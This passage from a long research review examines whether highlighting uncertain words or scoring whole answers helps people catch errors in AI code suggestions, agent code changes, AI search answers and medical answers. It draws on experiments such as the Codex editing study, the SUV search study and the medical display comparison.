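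The program was still wrong because it did not handle one special case that the tests did not cover. Highlights can only mark existing text, so even a perfect score could not have marked the missing code. The tally of earlier edits could not have recorded the problem either, because it counted changes to the tokens that Codex had written, and a programmer might have fixed the problem by adding new lines.

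Three of the nine people who had edit-model marks on this task submitted a program that passed the tests but failed the special case. So did three of the ten with generation-probability marks and two of the eleven without marks. These shares are similar, which suggests that programmers make this mistake with or without highlighting. Of those who made it, the three with edit-model marks submitted soonest, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 for the two without marks and 9.05 for the three with generation-probability marks. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the marks, but they call the analysis inconclusive. With only two or three people in each group, one fast worker could account for the difference.

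Missing code is a common enough error that designers should not assume highlights cover all errors just because they have good recall on existing tokens. In Base 7, a programmer could fix the only marked token, see every test pass, and reasonably stop looking, even though the code still contained an error.

### How much the experiment can support

The edit-model marks were close to an answer key because they showed programmers where six other people had already changed each program to correct it. The researchers acknowledge that this is a best case. Their result is good evidence that programmers can use accurate marks, but it doesn't show how accurate the marks would be on new code.

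The experiment was a more realistic test of generation probability, which any tool with access to the numbers can compute, but it covered only one model, three programs and one threshold. The researchers chose 0.694 to match the amount of marked text, so a lower threshold might have produced fewer false alarms. But lowering the threshold only removes marks, so the display would still have missed errors such as the wrong function name in Ugly Number and "List" in Most Common Word.

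The researchers chose three programs that all contained errors, so the experiment did not test what happens when marks appear in a correct program. Programmers might waste time on such a program or break it, and they would face this risk far more often with a tool whose suggestions are usually right. Participants could also run unit tests to find out if they had wrongly changed a correct token. Without good tests, a programmer might not notice the mistake for weeks.

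The participants and tasks also limit the result. Across all displays, people with less than a year of Python experience passed 8.3% of the tests, and those with more than five years passed 51.5%. Only four people were in the less experienced group, so the study cannot show whether beginners need different highlights. It also did not measure security or how easy the code would be to maintain.

People made better-targeted edits with the edit-model highlights, but the experiment does not establish that the highlights reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that someone still has to show that better-targeted edits lead to better oversight, and they warn that programmers might move their misplaced trust from the code to the highlights. *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, an entry in Microsoft's design guidance, uses the edit-model highlights as an example of a technique that could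 reduce overreliance.

### Could product logs train a general edit model?

The researchers say companies could address the answer-key problem because they already have the data to train a general edit model. Tools such as GitHub's Copilot record the code they suggest and what programmers then do with it. A model trained on enough of these records could predict which tokens of a new suggestion a programmer is likely to change.

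Such a model would learn what people change, and people also change correct code. They rename variables and adjust the layout to suit their own style, so a model trained on these edits would mark code that works. Filtering out these stylistic edits is difficult. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) used 854,139 lines from 215 open-source projects to study how long code written by AI agents lasts before someone modifies it. It compares counting every change with a stricter definition that ignores changes to names, values and formatting. The choice affected the size of the results but not their direction. For an edit model, the stricter definition could remove some of the most useful examples, because it ignores the kinds of changes that corrected the Codex programs. Those corrections included deleting a stray 0, changing "is_ugly" to "isUgly" and changing "List" to "list".

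Errors that people overlook are a harder problem because they leave no edits to learn from. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a statement in a program about what should be true at that point. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

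In the Codex experiment, a token was marked if at least four programmers edited it. If six programmers independently correct a program, and each has a 49% chance of noticing a certain kind of error, the chance that at least four edit the faulty token is only about 33%. A larger log would estimate the 49% more precisely but wouldn't raise it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these errors, but it would also mark more changes of style. An edit model is therefore most useful for errors that programmers can recognise but might take a while to find, and much less useful for errors that most of them miss.

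Gros and Devanbu took their labels from automatic repairs, so the labels do not depend on people in this way. They can include errors that no programmer noticed, provided a test exposes them. The researchers cite the Codex experiment as a reason to expect that programmers would benefit from such estimates, but they did not show their own marks to programmers.

In *From Guessing to Placeholding*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues at Tencent (2026) later used product logs to compare code suggestions with the code that users ended up with, and replaced the tokens that differed with gaps. They then trained code models to leave such gaps in new suggestions for the programmer to fill in. Like highlighting, this requires the model to predict which tokens the user would otherwise change.

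The company tested the method on 1.8 million real interactions. Suggestions with gaps reduced average editing actions from 4.89 to 3.06 and the time spent reading and editing from 3.3 to 2.3 seconds. Zhu and colleagues also tried placing gaps by a fixed threshold on entropy or on the model's confidence, without the special training. No threshold gave a net benefit, because badly placed gaps cancelled out the savings from good ones. This is consistent with the Codex experiment, where marks based on generation probability also failed.

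These results make a general edit model more plausible, but they don't settle how useful it would be for detecting errors. The suggestions averaged only 11 to 13 tokens. More importantly, the test measured effort rather than whether the finished code was right, so a wrong token that the user accepted without noticing would have counted as effort saved. The gaps also explain only part of the improvement in the laboratory. On a set of suggestions where annotators had judged gaps necessary, the edits needed to one model's output scored 60.8 before training, on a scale where 100 would mean a complete mismatch with the user's code. Training on users' final code without gaps reduced the score to 39.3, and training with gaps reduced it to 36.4.

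### Marks on long changes by coding agents

Programmers increasingly review code from agents, which can edit many files on their own before handing over the whole change. Good highlights could save more time here than in a short function, but there is also more correct code that could be highlighted by mistake. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a controlled experiment on whether uncertainty highlights help people review such changes, or a direct replication of the Codex experiment. *HiLDe* (2025), a tool that adds alternatives and explanations to highlighted tokens, was designed in response to the failure of plain generation-probability highlights.

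There is demand for such marks. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held workshops with 17 practitioners to design a review tool for changes that span several files. The practitioners complained most that agents present risky and routine code in the same way, which forces reviewers to read everything with equal care. The researchers then surveyed 43 people about a prototype. Many wanted traffic-light colours to show how confident the model was in each part of a change, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort. But the respondents had only watched an animated demonstration, and about a third of them had taken part in the earlier workshops.

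Meta has tried highlighting in real code review, though not specifically on code written by agents. It already had a language model that predicts whether a proposed change will cause an outage. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) highlighted the blocks of code that seemed to matter most to the prediction, based on the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each part of its input. They checked the highlights against past outages for which experts had identified the responsible lines. The two highest-ranked blocks contained a responsible line in 53.85% of cases and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average. This is clearly better than picking blocks at random, but almost all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test set was very small.

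Of the 55 pieces of feedback on the highlights in the company's review tool, 48 were negative. Engineers complained about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. Because the highlights showed where the model's attention fell, they could also mark code that made a change look safer. People who dislike a feature may be more likely to send feedback, and Liu and colleagues treat the responses as help with debugging. They have not measured whether the highlights prevent outages.

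Errors are rare enough that the task would be hard even with better highlights. About two changes in a thousand cause an outage at Meta, and an earlier version of the risk model caught just over 40% of outages by flagging the riskiest 10% of changes. At those rates, an engineer would see about 125 flagged changes for each one that causes an outage. If the highlights cover the responsible lines about half the time, they would mark the cause of an outage in about one of every 230 flagged changes.

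In another Meta project, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) built Spotlight, a tool that deals directly with agents' code (*From Code Review to Code Critique*). A language model proposes the parts of a change that most need human attention, then checks its own proposals. The researchers tested Spotlight on 298 changes written with AI assistants, 208 of which had problems that human reviewers had pointed out. In 9.8% of those 208 changes, at least one of Spotlight's top five marks fell on a real defect, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer.

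Meta also lets the author of a change merge it without a colleague reviewing it first if Spotlight marks nothing, another score indicates that the agent followed its instructions, and the author confirms that the change is correct. The published scores suggest that a lack of marks is weak evidence of safety. Spotlight marked nothing in about 62% of the clean changes, but also in about 42% of the problematic ones.

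Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to changes that went through this process in live use. Engineers later reversed 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Teams had volunteered for the trial and saw several new signals at once, so neither result isolates the effect of the highlights.

The closest controlled evidence on longer programs comes from a study of written review comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of programs with planted flaws, ranging from 75 to 528 lines. Each developer was meant to review one program unaided, one with comments from ChatGPT and one with comments that correctly identified every planted flaw, but not everyone completed all three. The researchers told the developers that an AI had written both sets of comments.

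Developers who were given comments mostly stayed at the places the comments pointed to. With ChatGPT's comments, they found more minor problems than they did unaided, but did not find more of the serious ones. The main danger of incomplete marks on a long change is that reviewers who stay near the marks are less likely to find an error elsewhere. The survival rates in the Codex experiment showed no sign of this effect, but those programs were short enough to read in full.

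Even the complete set of comments did not save time, because developers still had to understand each one and check it against the code. The edit-model marks were almost as complete and did seem to save time, perhaps because the tasks differed. The Codex participants could make a small correction and run the tests, but most of the flaws that Tufano and colleagues planted concerned documentation, structure or other maintenance issues, which a reviewer has to judge and describe in writing.

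*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which people would review real changes made by agents. Some would see only the code, some would also see the full record of the agent's steps, and some would also see selected evidence from that record. The main measure would be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. A trial of uncertainty highlighting could use the same measure if it also counted how often reviewers rejected correct changes.

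## Do highlights help people catch wrong facts in AI search answers?

Someone who doubts a fact in an AI search answer has to look it up again, whereas a programmer can test a doubtful line of code. Highlights in search answers can therefore help only if they prompt another search and that search turns up the right answer. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this from the spring of 2023, in which people chose between cars. Without highlights, people usually accepted the tool's figures. When doubtful figures were shown in red, about twice as many people chose correctly on a question that the tool tended to get wrong. However, the researchers had arranged for the red marks to fall mostly on errors and for a second search to return the correct figure.

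### What people do when nothing is marked

The researchers first compared AI search with ordinary search. They recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five tasks, participants chose between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) for its length.

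One group looked up the measurements with a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned a list of links. The other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and gave no sources. Both groups' last task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made it look smaller than the other vehicle when it was actually roomier.

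| Measure | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task, in minutes | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice, last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the search experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

AI search halved the time people took and did not detectably reduce accuracy on the first four tasks. On the last task, fewer than half of the people using AI search chose correctly, but they rated the reliability of their results about the same as the other group did (p = 0.91). This suggests that most people who got a wrong answer didn't notice.

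Search logs from the last task show that all 51 people with AI search made choices that matched the answers it gave them. Thirty of them asked only one question, and the tool gave 23 a wrong answer and 7 a right one. Ten people asked two questions, and six of them chose correctly and four wrongly. The remaining eleven asked four or more questions, received only correct answers and all chose correctly.

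Most of the 23 pasted the task's question into the tool, while the 7 who got a right answer tended to put it in their own words. The error therefore depended partly on the wording, and rewording the question might have exposed it, but nobody asked again after getting the wrong answer. An earlier version of the research, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), notes that the cargo figure was abnormally small, so participants had a clue even without highlights.

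The 93% accuracy for ordinary search is somewhat less certain than it looks, because about ten of the 90 recruits seem to be missing from the comparison. The published estimates correspond to 27 of 29 people choosing correctly with ordinary search and 24 of 51 with AI search. If all ten missing people had used ordinary search and chosen wrongly, its accuracy would have been 69%, still well above the 47% for AI search.

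### Marking the doubtful measurements

For the highlighting experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 120 people and gave all of them AI search. They switched to the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 did not return token probabilities. The tool coloured a measurement red if its generation probability was 50% or less. For a number such as 47.2, it used the probability of the token "47". One group saw only the red marks, another also saw green on all other measurements, and a control group saw plain text.

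Highlights could appear only on measurements, so an unusual verb or adjective could not cause a false alarm. This may be one reason generation probability seemed to work here after failing to help programmers, who saw marks on correct words such as "if" and "return".

Each participant did two tasks that the tool nearly always got right, then one with the 4Runner that it was likely to get wrong.

| Measure | No marks | Red only | Red and green |
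|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, last task | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries per task, first two tasks | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Queries, last task | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rated reliability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rating of the search experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both kinds of highlighting produced statistically significant improvements in accuracy on the last task (p = 0.02 for red only, p < 0.01 for red and green). With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on each improvement is about ±21 percentage points, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger than the table shows. The 5-point gap between the two kinds of highlighting could easily be due to chance.

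On the first two tasks, accuracy was high in all three groups. People with highlights did not start rejecting right answers, but they had little reason to, because red marks seldom appeared on those tasks.

In their appendix, Spatharioti and colleagues report that both groups with highlights took longer than the control group on the last task, and that the group with red and green highlights was also slower on the first two (p = 0.04). This qualifies their summary that highlights improved decisions "without affecting other outcomes". A designer would want the extra time on the last task, since people were checking a wrong answer, but the extra time on the earlier tasks is a drawback.

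None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, but two came close. Reliability ratings were lower with red highlights only, and ratings of the search experience were lower with red and green highlights (p = 0.06 in both cases). The groups were too small to rule out that people like a tool slightly less when it shows which text is uncertain. Participants who saw highlights were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. Spatharioti and colleagues suggest that the highlights made them think about reliability.

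### Why more people chose correctly

The gain came largely from people asking again. To isolate this effect, the researchers looked at participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison, such as which of the two cars had the higher ratio of cargo space to length, and counted how many went on to make another meaningful query. The figures combine the two kinds of highlighting.

| Group | Followed up on the second task (tool right) | Followed up on the last task (tool wrong) |
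|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Marks | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

With highlights, people checked wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones, whereas without them they were equally unlikely to check either. These numbers are small, though, and the people who started with the full comparison were not exactly the same on both tasks.

The highlights may also have led to some unnecessary checking, since 21% of people with highlights followed up on a correct answer, compared with 11% of those without. The difference is only a few people, so it may be due to chance.

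Even under these favourable conditions, 16 of the 31 people did not follow up on the wrong answer. Some may have missed or misunderstood the red mark, and others may have noticed it but decided that another query was not worth the effort. The researchers paid everyone a flat $5 with no bonus for accuracy, so participants lost no money by choosing the wrong car. Someone spending their own money on a car might check more often.

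### How the set-up favoured the marks

The experiment is good evidence that people act on an accurate cue when checking takes only one more query. It is much weaker evidence of how highlights would perform in a real search tool, because the researchers controlled when the model would be wrong. They put the true measurements into the model's instructions for every query except the first in the last task.

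This made the marks line up with the errors. A language model that has a figure in its prompt will usually repeat it with high probability, so most figures in the first two tasks were correct and were not marked red. On the first query of the last task, GPT-3 had to rely on its training, and it often produced a wrong figure with low probability. The human judgements in the SpanUQ test showed that real marks are much less accurate.

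The arrangement also made a second query unusually useful, because the researchers had by then changed the model's instructions to give it the true measurements. Even a question repeated word for word could return a corrected answer, although at temperature 0, the setting used here, it would normally return the same one. In an ordinary tool, a second query may repeat the error. The arrangement was the same for all three groups, so the comparison between them is fair.

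Among people whose first query asked for the full comparison, highlights increased the share who asked again about the wrong answer from 11% to 48% (38 percentage points before rounding). If all the second queries led to the right choice, accuracy in this group would also rise by about 38 points. If half of them repeated the error, accuracy would rise by only about 19. When a model repeats an error every time, asking it again cannot help, and the matching answers may look like confirmation. The searcher would then need a different source.

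The wrong answers in the first experiment were probably somewhere between these extremes. The researchers had not supplied the true measurements, but some wordings of the question produced the right answer. Nobody asked again after a wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show how often a second attempt would have worked.

The marks also benefited from being new to participants. A participant in the red-only group would typically have completed two tasks with few or no marks before a red figure appeared in the third. The mark therefore stood out, and the participant had seen few false alarms that could weaken its effect. Someone who uses a search tool every day might see hundreds of marks, many of them on correct figures.

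Errors are also rarer in practice than they were here, where one task in three contained an error. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on 4,326 searches based on a standard set of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3.

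Suppose 9 of every 100 answers contain a wrong figure, and a detector marks 60% of the wrong answers (about 5) and 10% of the right ones (about 9). Suppose also that people follow up as often as they did in the experiment, which was 48% of the time on marked answers, 21% on unmarked ones, and 11% when the tool had no highlights. If every follow-up query returned the correct figure, people with highlights would catch about 3 of the 9 errors, and people without them about 1. The highlights would lead to about 14 additional queries per 100 answers, or around six for each additional error caught.

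Six quick queries may be worth running to avoid a bad purchase, but probably not to settle a trivial question. Spatharioti and colleagues make a similar point about numbers that need only be roughly right, such as the calories in a food. The calculation also assumes that people would keep responding to marks even if nearly two thirds were false alarms, but the programmers in the Codex experiment mostly ignored marks of that kind.

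### Highlights in tools that search the web

The tool in these experiments gave no sources. Newer AI search tools link to the web pages they retrieve, so a reader can check a claim by opening a page instead of asking the model again. Few people do this unprompted. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured how often users of several chat systems hovered over a reference to preview it or clicked on it. Both rates stayed below 25% on every system, and ChatGPT had the highest engagement, with about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

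*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the United States, and only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot provided. But someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they verify answers, while accepting the other nine unchecked. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that putting web search next to a chatbot does not end overreliance, because users still have to decide which answers need checking. Highlights could help them decide.

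Google built such marks into its Gemini chatbot. Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* explains that when the user clicks a button under an answer, the system searches for web content that is likely to be similar to or different from the answer's statements. It marks a statement green if it finds similar content, and links to that content. This method does not depend on the model's own uncertainty, so it could flag a false statement that the model wrote with high probability. It could also mark a false statement green if many websites repeat it. Users have to request the marks, so the feature is of little help to someone who doesn't suspect that the answer is wrong.

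Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how people respond to highlights in AI search answers. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 adults in the United States real answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Of these, 817 saw the answers with coloured highlights and 814 saw the same text without them. Li and Aral highlighted the text by hand, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims for which they found conflicting evidence online. They removed the links from both versions.

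Highlights lowered trust by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.18. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it signals high or low confidence, but their figures suggest that the orange marks caused most of the drop. People trusted answers with only orange marks 0.34 points less than answers with both colours. If about half of the highlighted answers had only orange marks and the rest had both colours, people trusted the answers with both colours about as much as plain text. No group saw only green marks, so the experiment did not measure their effect alone.

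The experiment cannot show whether this loss of trust was useful caution or needless doubt, because participants rated the answers without making a decision that could be right or wrong. Li and Aral noticed errors in two of Google's nine answers. The one about fighting inflation included measures against deflation, and the one about vaccines gave too narrow an age range for a booster. Highlights lowered trust in both, but also in the answers about taxes, healthcare and climate change.

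Highlighting shortened reading time, the opposite of its effect in the car experiment. People spent about 5 seconds less on each highlighted answer, out of roughly 50, and still less when all the marks were orange. They also clicked less, but the links had been removed, so we can't tell whether they would have checked sources. The two experiments most likely differed because the car buyers had a search box and a choice to make, so a red figure gave them a reason to look further. Li and Aral's participants only had to rate the text, and an orange mark may have made that easier by giving them a verdict.

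Highlights can also make answers easier to check. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool for people who send an AI agent to find something on the web. The tool highlights evidence for the agent's answer on the pages the agent visited, so people can see where to look for support rather than what to doubt. Participants' average rating of how easy it was to verify an answer was 4.43 with HANSEL and 2.43 with the comparison interface, and ten participants said the highlights drew their attention to relevant evidence. These ratings suggest that checking took less effort, but they do not show that people caught more wrong answers.

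Marking individual uncertain words may not be useful, even when people can easily check the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered medical questions with an AI's help and could open links or search the web. Those who saw individual words marked did not check wrong answers detectably more often than right ones.

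## Does marking single words make people more careful than scoring the whole answer?

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested in a medical experiment whether people use an AI's answer differently when uncertainty is shown for single words rather than for the whole answer. Marking single words did not make people more careful. Those who saw doubtful words in red agreed with the AI more often than those who saw plain text, both when it was right and when it was wrong, though the effect was small enough that it could be due to chance. People who saw one score for the whole answer neither agreed more often nor answered more questions correctly than those who saw plain text.

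### Eight questions and four displays

The researchers recruited 275 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and kept the 192 who passed their screening and attention checks. They looked for people with a university degree who had used language models before and did not work in medicine. To compare four displays, they randomly assigned 48 people to each.

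Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. For each question, participants read an AI answer of one or two paragraphs before choosing yes or no. The AI was wrong on four questions, so someone who always agreed with it would get half right. Each answer came with links to sources, and a Google search panel sat beside it. The researchers logged whether people used either.

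One group saw only the text and links. A second also saw a single score under the answer, such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%". The third saw a diagram that split the answer's argument into steps, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer as a heatmap, with uncertain words in red, and could set how uncertain a word had to be to turn red.

One question was whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved spironolactone for treating acne. It has not, although doctors do prescribe it for acne. The AI answered yes and explained in two paragraphs how the drug lowers the hormones that contribute to acne. Most of the explanation is sound, so a reader who judged the answer by its reasoning would probably accept it. But one of the listed sources was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means that the regulator has not approved the use. Someone who looked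 at the sources had a good chance of spotting the mistake.

### More agreement, but no more correct answers

The table shows how often people agreed with the AI and how often their final answers were correct. The figures are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between questions.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Answered correctly |
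|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scored reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Marked words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Only the marked words changed overall agreement by a statistically significant amount compared with plain text (p ≤ 0.05). The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy or time taken.

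Marking words raised agreement by almost the same amount for right answers (5.9 points) and wrong answers (5.6 points), so accuracy did not improve. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who saw marked words would accept about six more of each, and the extra good and bad decisions would cancel out.

People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, by 31.0 points with plain text and 31.3 with marked words. With one score for the whole answer, the gap was 21.5 points, because people accepted fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones. The researchers found no significant difference in this gap between the displays, so the lower figure may be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that a single score helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

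If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give 79.3% accuracy with plain text and 84.0% with marked words. As in the car-price experiment, accuracy would be higher with marked words even though people missed more errors.

### Which answers people checked

Scoring the reasoning steps barely changed agreement but reduced checking. According to the paper, the probability of clicking a link fell from 55.7% with plain text to 31.8%, and the probability of a web search fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. People who saw the scored steps were also more likely to say they had based their decision on the AI's answer (74.3%, compared with 67.5% for plain text).

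The drop in searches does not seem to have extended to wrong answers, where less checking does the most harm. People with scored steps searched on 33.9% of the wrong answers, almost the same as the plain-text group's overall rate of 34.2%, but on only 15.7% of the right answers. In the plain-text group, checking did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. The steps may therefore have mostly saved people unnecessary searches, although they did not save any measurable time.

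The figures for link clicks are harder to interpret because they conflict. In the paper's text, people with scored steps clicked links on 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones. Half the answers were right, so the overall rate should be about 16%, but the text elsewhere gives 31.8%. A table gives different figures again, 20.2% and 36.6%. Some of these percentages may be the average number of clicks per question, because the confidence interval for one figure in the table extends to 103%, which is impossible for a share. The table also shows far fewer clicks with scored steps than with plain text, so the drop is probably real, though its size is unclear.

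People who saw a single score also checked somewhat selectively, reporting that they used a web search for 51.2% of the wrong answers and 39.7% of the right ones. With marked words, there was no detectable difference between wrong and right answers. This counts against marking words more than the rise in agreement does, because the marks are meant to show people where to check.

The single score and the scored steps also lowered people's confidence in their own answers. On a five-point scale, confidence averaged 4.25 with plain text, 4.09 with the single score and 3.96 with the scored steps. Marked words had no detectable effect (4.16). Some loss of confidence was justified, since every group got about a third of the questions wrong. The coarser displays made people more cautious than marked words did in the limited sense that people were less confident, but this did not help them find more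 errors.

### Did the marks reassure people?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word marks provide "local reassurance", which makes people more willing to accept the answer as a whole. A reader who sees a few red words in a long paragraph might assume the rest is correct. This explanation fits the rise in agreement and the finding that word marks did not lower people's confidence in their own answers.

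More direct measures do not support the idea that the marks reassured people. People with marked words rated their confidence in the AI's answers at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for plain text. They were also slightly less likely to say they had used the AI's answer to decide (63.5% against 67.5%), but neither difference was significant. The marks could still have reassured people who did not notice or report it.

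It is easier to explain why the marks did not help: they could fall on words that did not affect the choice. In the spironolactone answer, the choice between yes and no depends on the phrase "FDA-approved", and the answer contains more than a hundred other words. A red mark on one of those may be a fair warning about that word, but it does not help people choose. Two of the other wrong answers also depended on a single word. The AI claimed that the FDA approved dupilumab for asthma "after" approving it for a sinus condition, when the order was the reverse. It also called blood clots a "common" side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella, when they are serious but uncommon. Word marks could have exposed all three errors if they had singled out those words. In the car experiment, where red marks did help, they could appear only on the measurements that people needed for their choice.

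The fourth wrong answer shows where scoring a unit larger than a word would work better. The AI claimed that the allergy drug Benadryl does not contain more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort. Rhinocort is a steroid, and the answer counted its anti-inflammatory effect as "antihistamine activity". Each word in that passage may be likely, but the inference from anti-inflammatory to antihistamine is wrong. A low score for that inference would describe the problem better than marking any single word red.

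Some participants said the word marks guided their attention to places that needed checking, while others called them "visual noise", much as a programmer in the Codex experiment had done. One participant wanted to double-check when an answer contained many red words, using the amount of red as a rough score for the whole answer. A single number could have provided that score more simply.

### Did the scored steps take the place of checking?

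The researchers think that people treated the diagram of scored steps as a form of checking and so felt less need to look elsewhere. This explanation has more support, because people with scored steps clicked fewer links, ran fewer searches and said they relied more on the AI. Twelve people in this group did no checking, compared with five in the single-score group and four in the marked-words group. One of the twelve said that the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

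But the group that saw the diagram accepted about as many wrong answers as the plain-text group (51.9% against 51.7%), and people who trusted the diagram blindly should have accepted more. They also used search mainly to check answers that were wrong. The diagram may have helped them judge which answers to check.

It is also unclear whether the steps made people trust the AI more. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that they did, citing an additional analysis in which the scored-steps group had the highest confidence in the AI's answers (3.52) and the plain-text group the lowest (3.24). In their main analysis, however, the scored-steps group had the lowest confidence (3.44, compared with 3.58 for plain text), and no two displays differed significantly.

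### Were people already sceptical, or were the questions too hard?

Another explanation is that participants were already so wary that a warning added little. The plain-text group, which saw no marks, rejected nearly half of the wrong answers, and one of its members reported checking every answer independently. Participants were well educated, the questions were about medicine, and a search panel was always in view, all of which would encourage checking. Some participants also found broken or irrelevant links and took them as evidence that the AI had made a mistake.

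But wary people do not check everything. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they checked AI output only when an answer seemed wrong or strange, and the spironolactone answer would not seem strange to someone without medical training. People who check this way still miss many errors that marked words could help them catch. Their scepticism also cannot explain why people who saw marked words became less sceptical than those who saw plain text.

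The researchers also suggest that the questions were too hard for checking to help. One participant reported verifying information carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. If most people could not find the correct answers even when they looked, no display could have improved their accuracy by prompting them to check.

An earlier experiment on hedged wording, from September 2023, used the same eight questions and makes this less convincing. One group had no AI answers but could look up anything, and they answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, more than any group in the later experiment. On the four questions that the AI got wrong, they were correct 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedging. The questions were hard, but people could often answer them by searching, and much of the difficulty seems to have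 come from reading a fluent wrong answer first. The comparison with the later experiment is loose because the AI's answers were worded differently and the participants came from a different website.

### Were the scores too poor to use?

Villavicencio and colleagues did not calibrate the scores, because they wanted to show people the kind of estimate existing systems might provide. They point out that such estimates are often overconfident, which could explain why none of the displays improved accuracy.

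The whole-answer scores, however, were quite informative on these questions. The display showed an uncertainty of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. The wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in eleven of the twelve possible pairings of a wrong answer with one of these right answers.

Rejecting every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have caught three of the four errors. The people who saw these scores accepted 55.1% of the wrong answers, so most of them cannot have followed this rule. Nobody told them how well the scores matched the truth, so they could not have known that it would work. One participant complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Another said they had to "really dig" when the score was around 50%.

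Seven scores are far too few to judge the method that produced them. But they suggest that better scores alone would not have been enough, at least for the single-score display. People also need a reason to believe a score and an idea of what to do at a given level.

### Is granularity the cause?

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of marking single words instead of scoring the whole answer, because the displays differed in other ways. Each used a different scoring method, so the word marks and the whole-answer score could differ on how doubtful an answer was. The displays also looked very different, and only the marked-words group could adjust a threshold. Raising it would remove red marks and might make any answer look safer.

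The form of a display can matter even when it contains no uncertainty scores. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested this with 125 undergraduates, who judged worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students read the solution as ordinary text. Others saw the same steps as a diagram of linked boxes that they could step through one at a time, next to a summary of the problem. Students who saw the diagram judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who read the text.

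Nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than either group. Students with the diagram identified the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for students with ordinary text. This result is more convincing because a student cannot find the faulty step just by assuming that every solution is wrong. Students who stepped through colour-coded text or lines of simple code also beat the ordinary-text group, and the three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another.

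A diagram could therefore have affected the medical participants with or without scores on its steps. It did not improve their accuracy, probably because medical answers have to be checked differently from mathematics solutions. A student can find a mistake in a mathematics solution by following the steps, since everything needed is on the page. But following the argument about spironolactone doesn't show whether the FDA has approved it, so the reader has to open a source. People with the diagram did this less often.

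### How certain is the effect of word marks?

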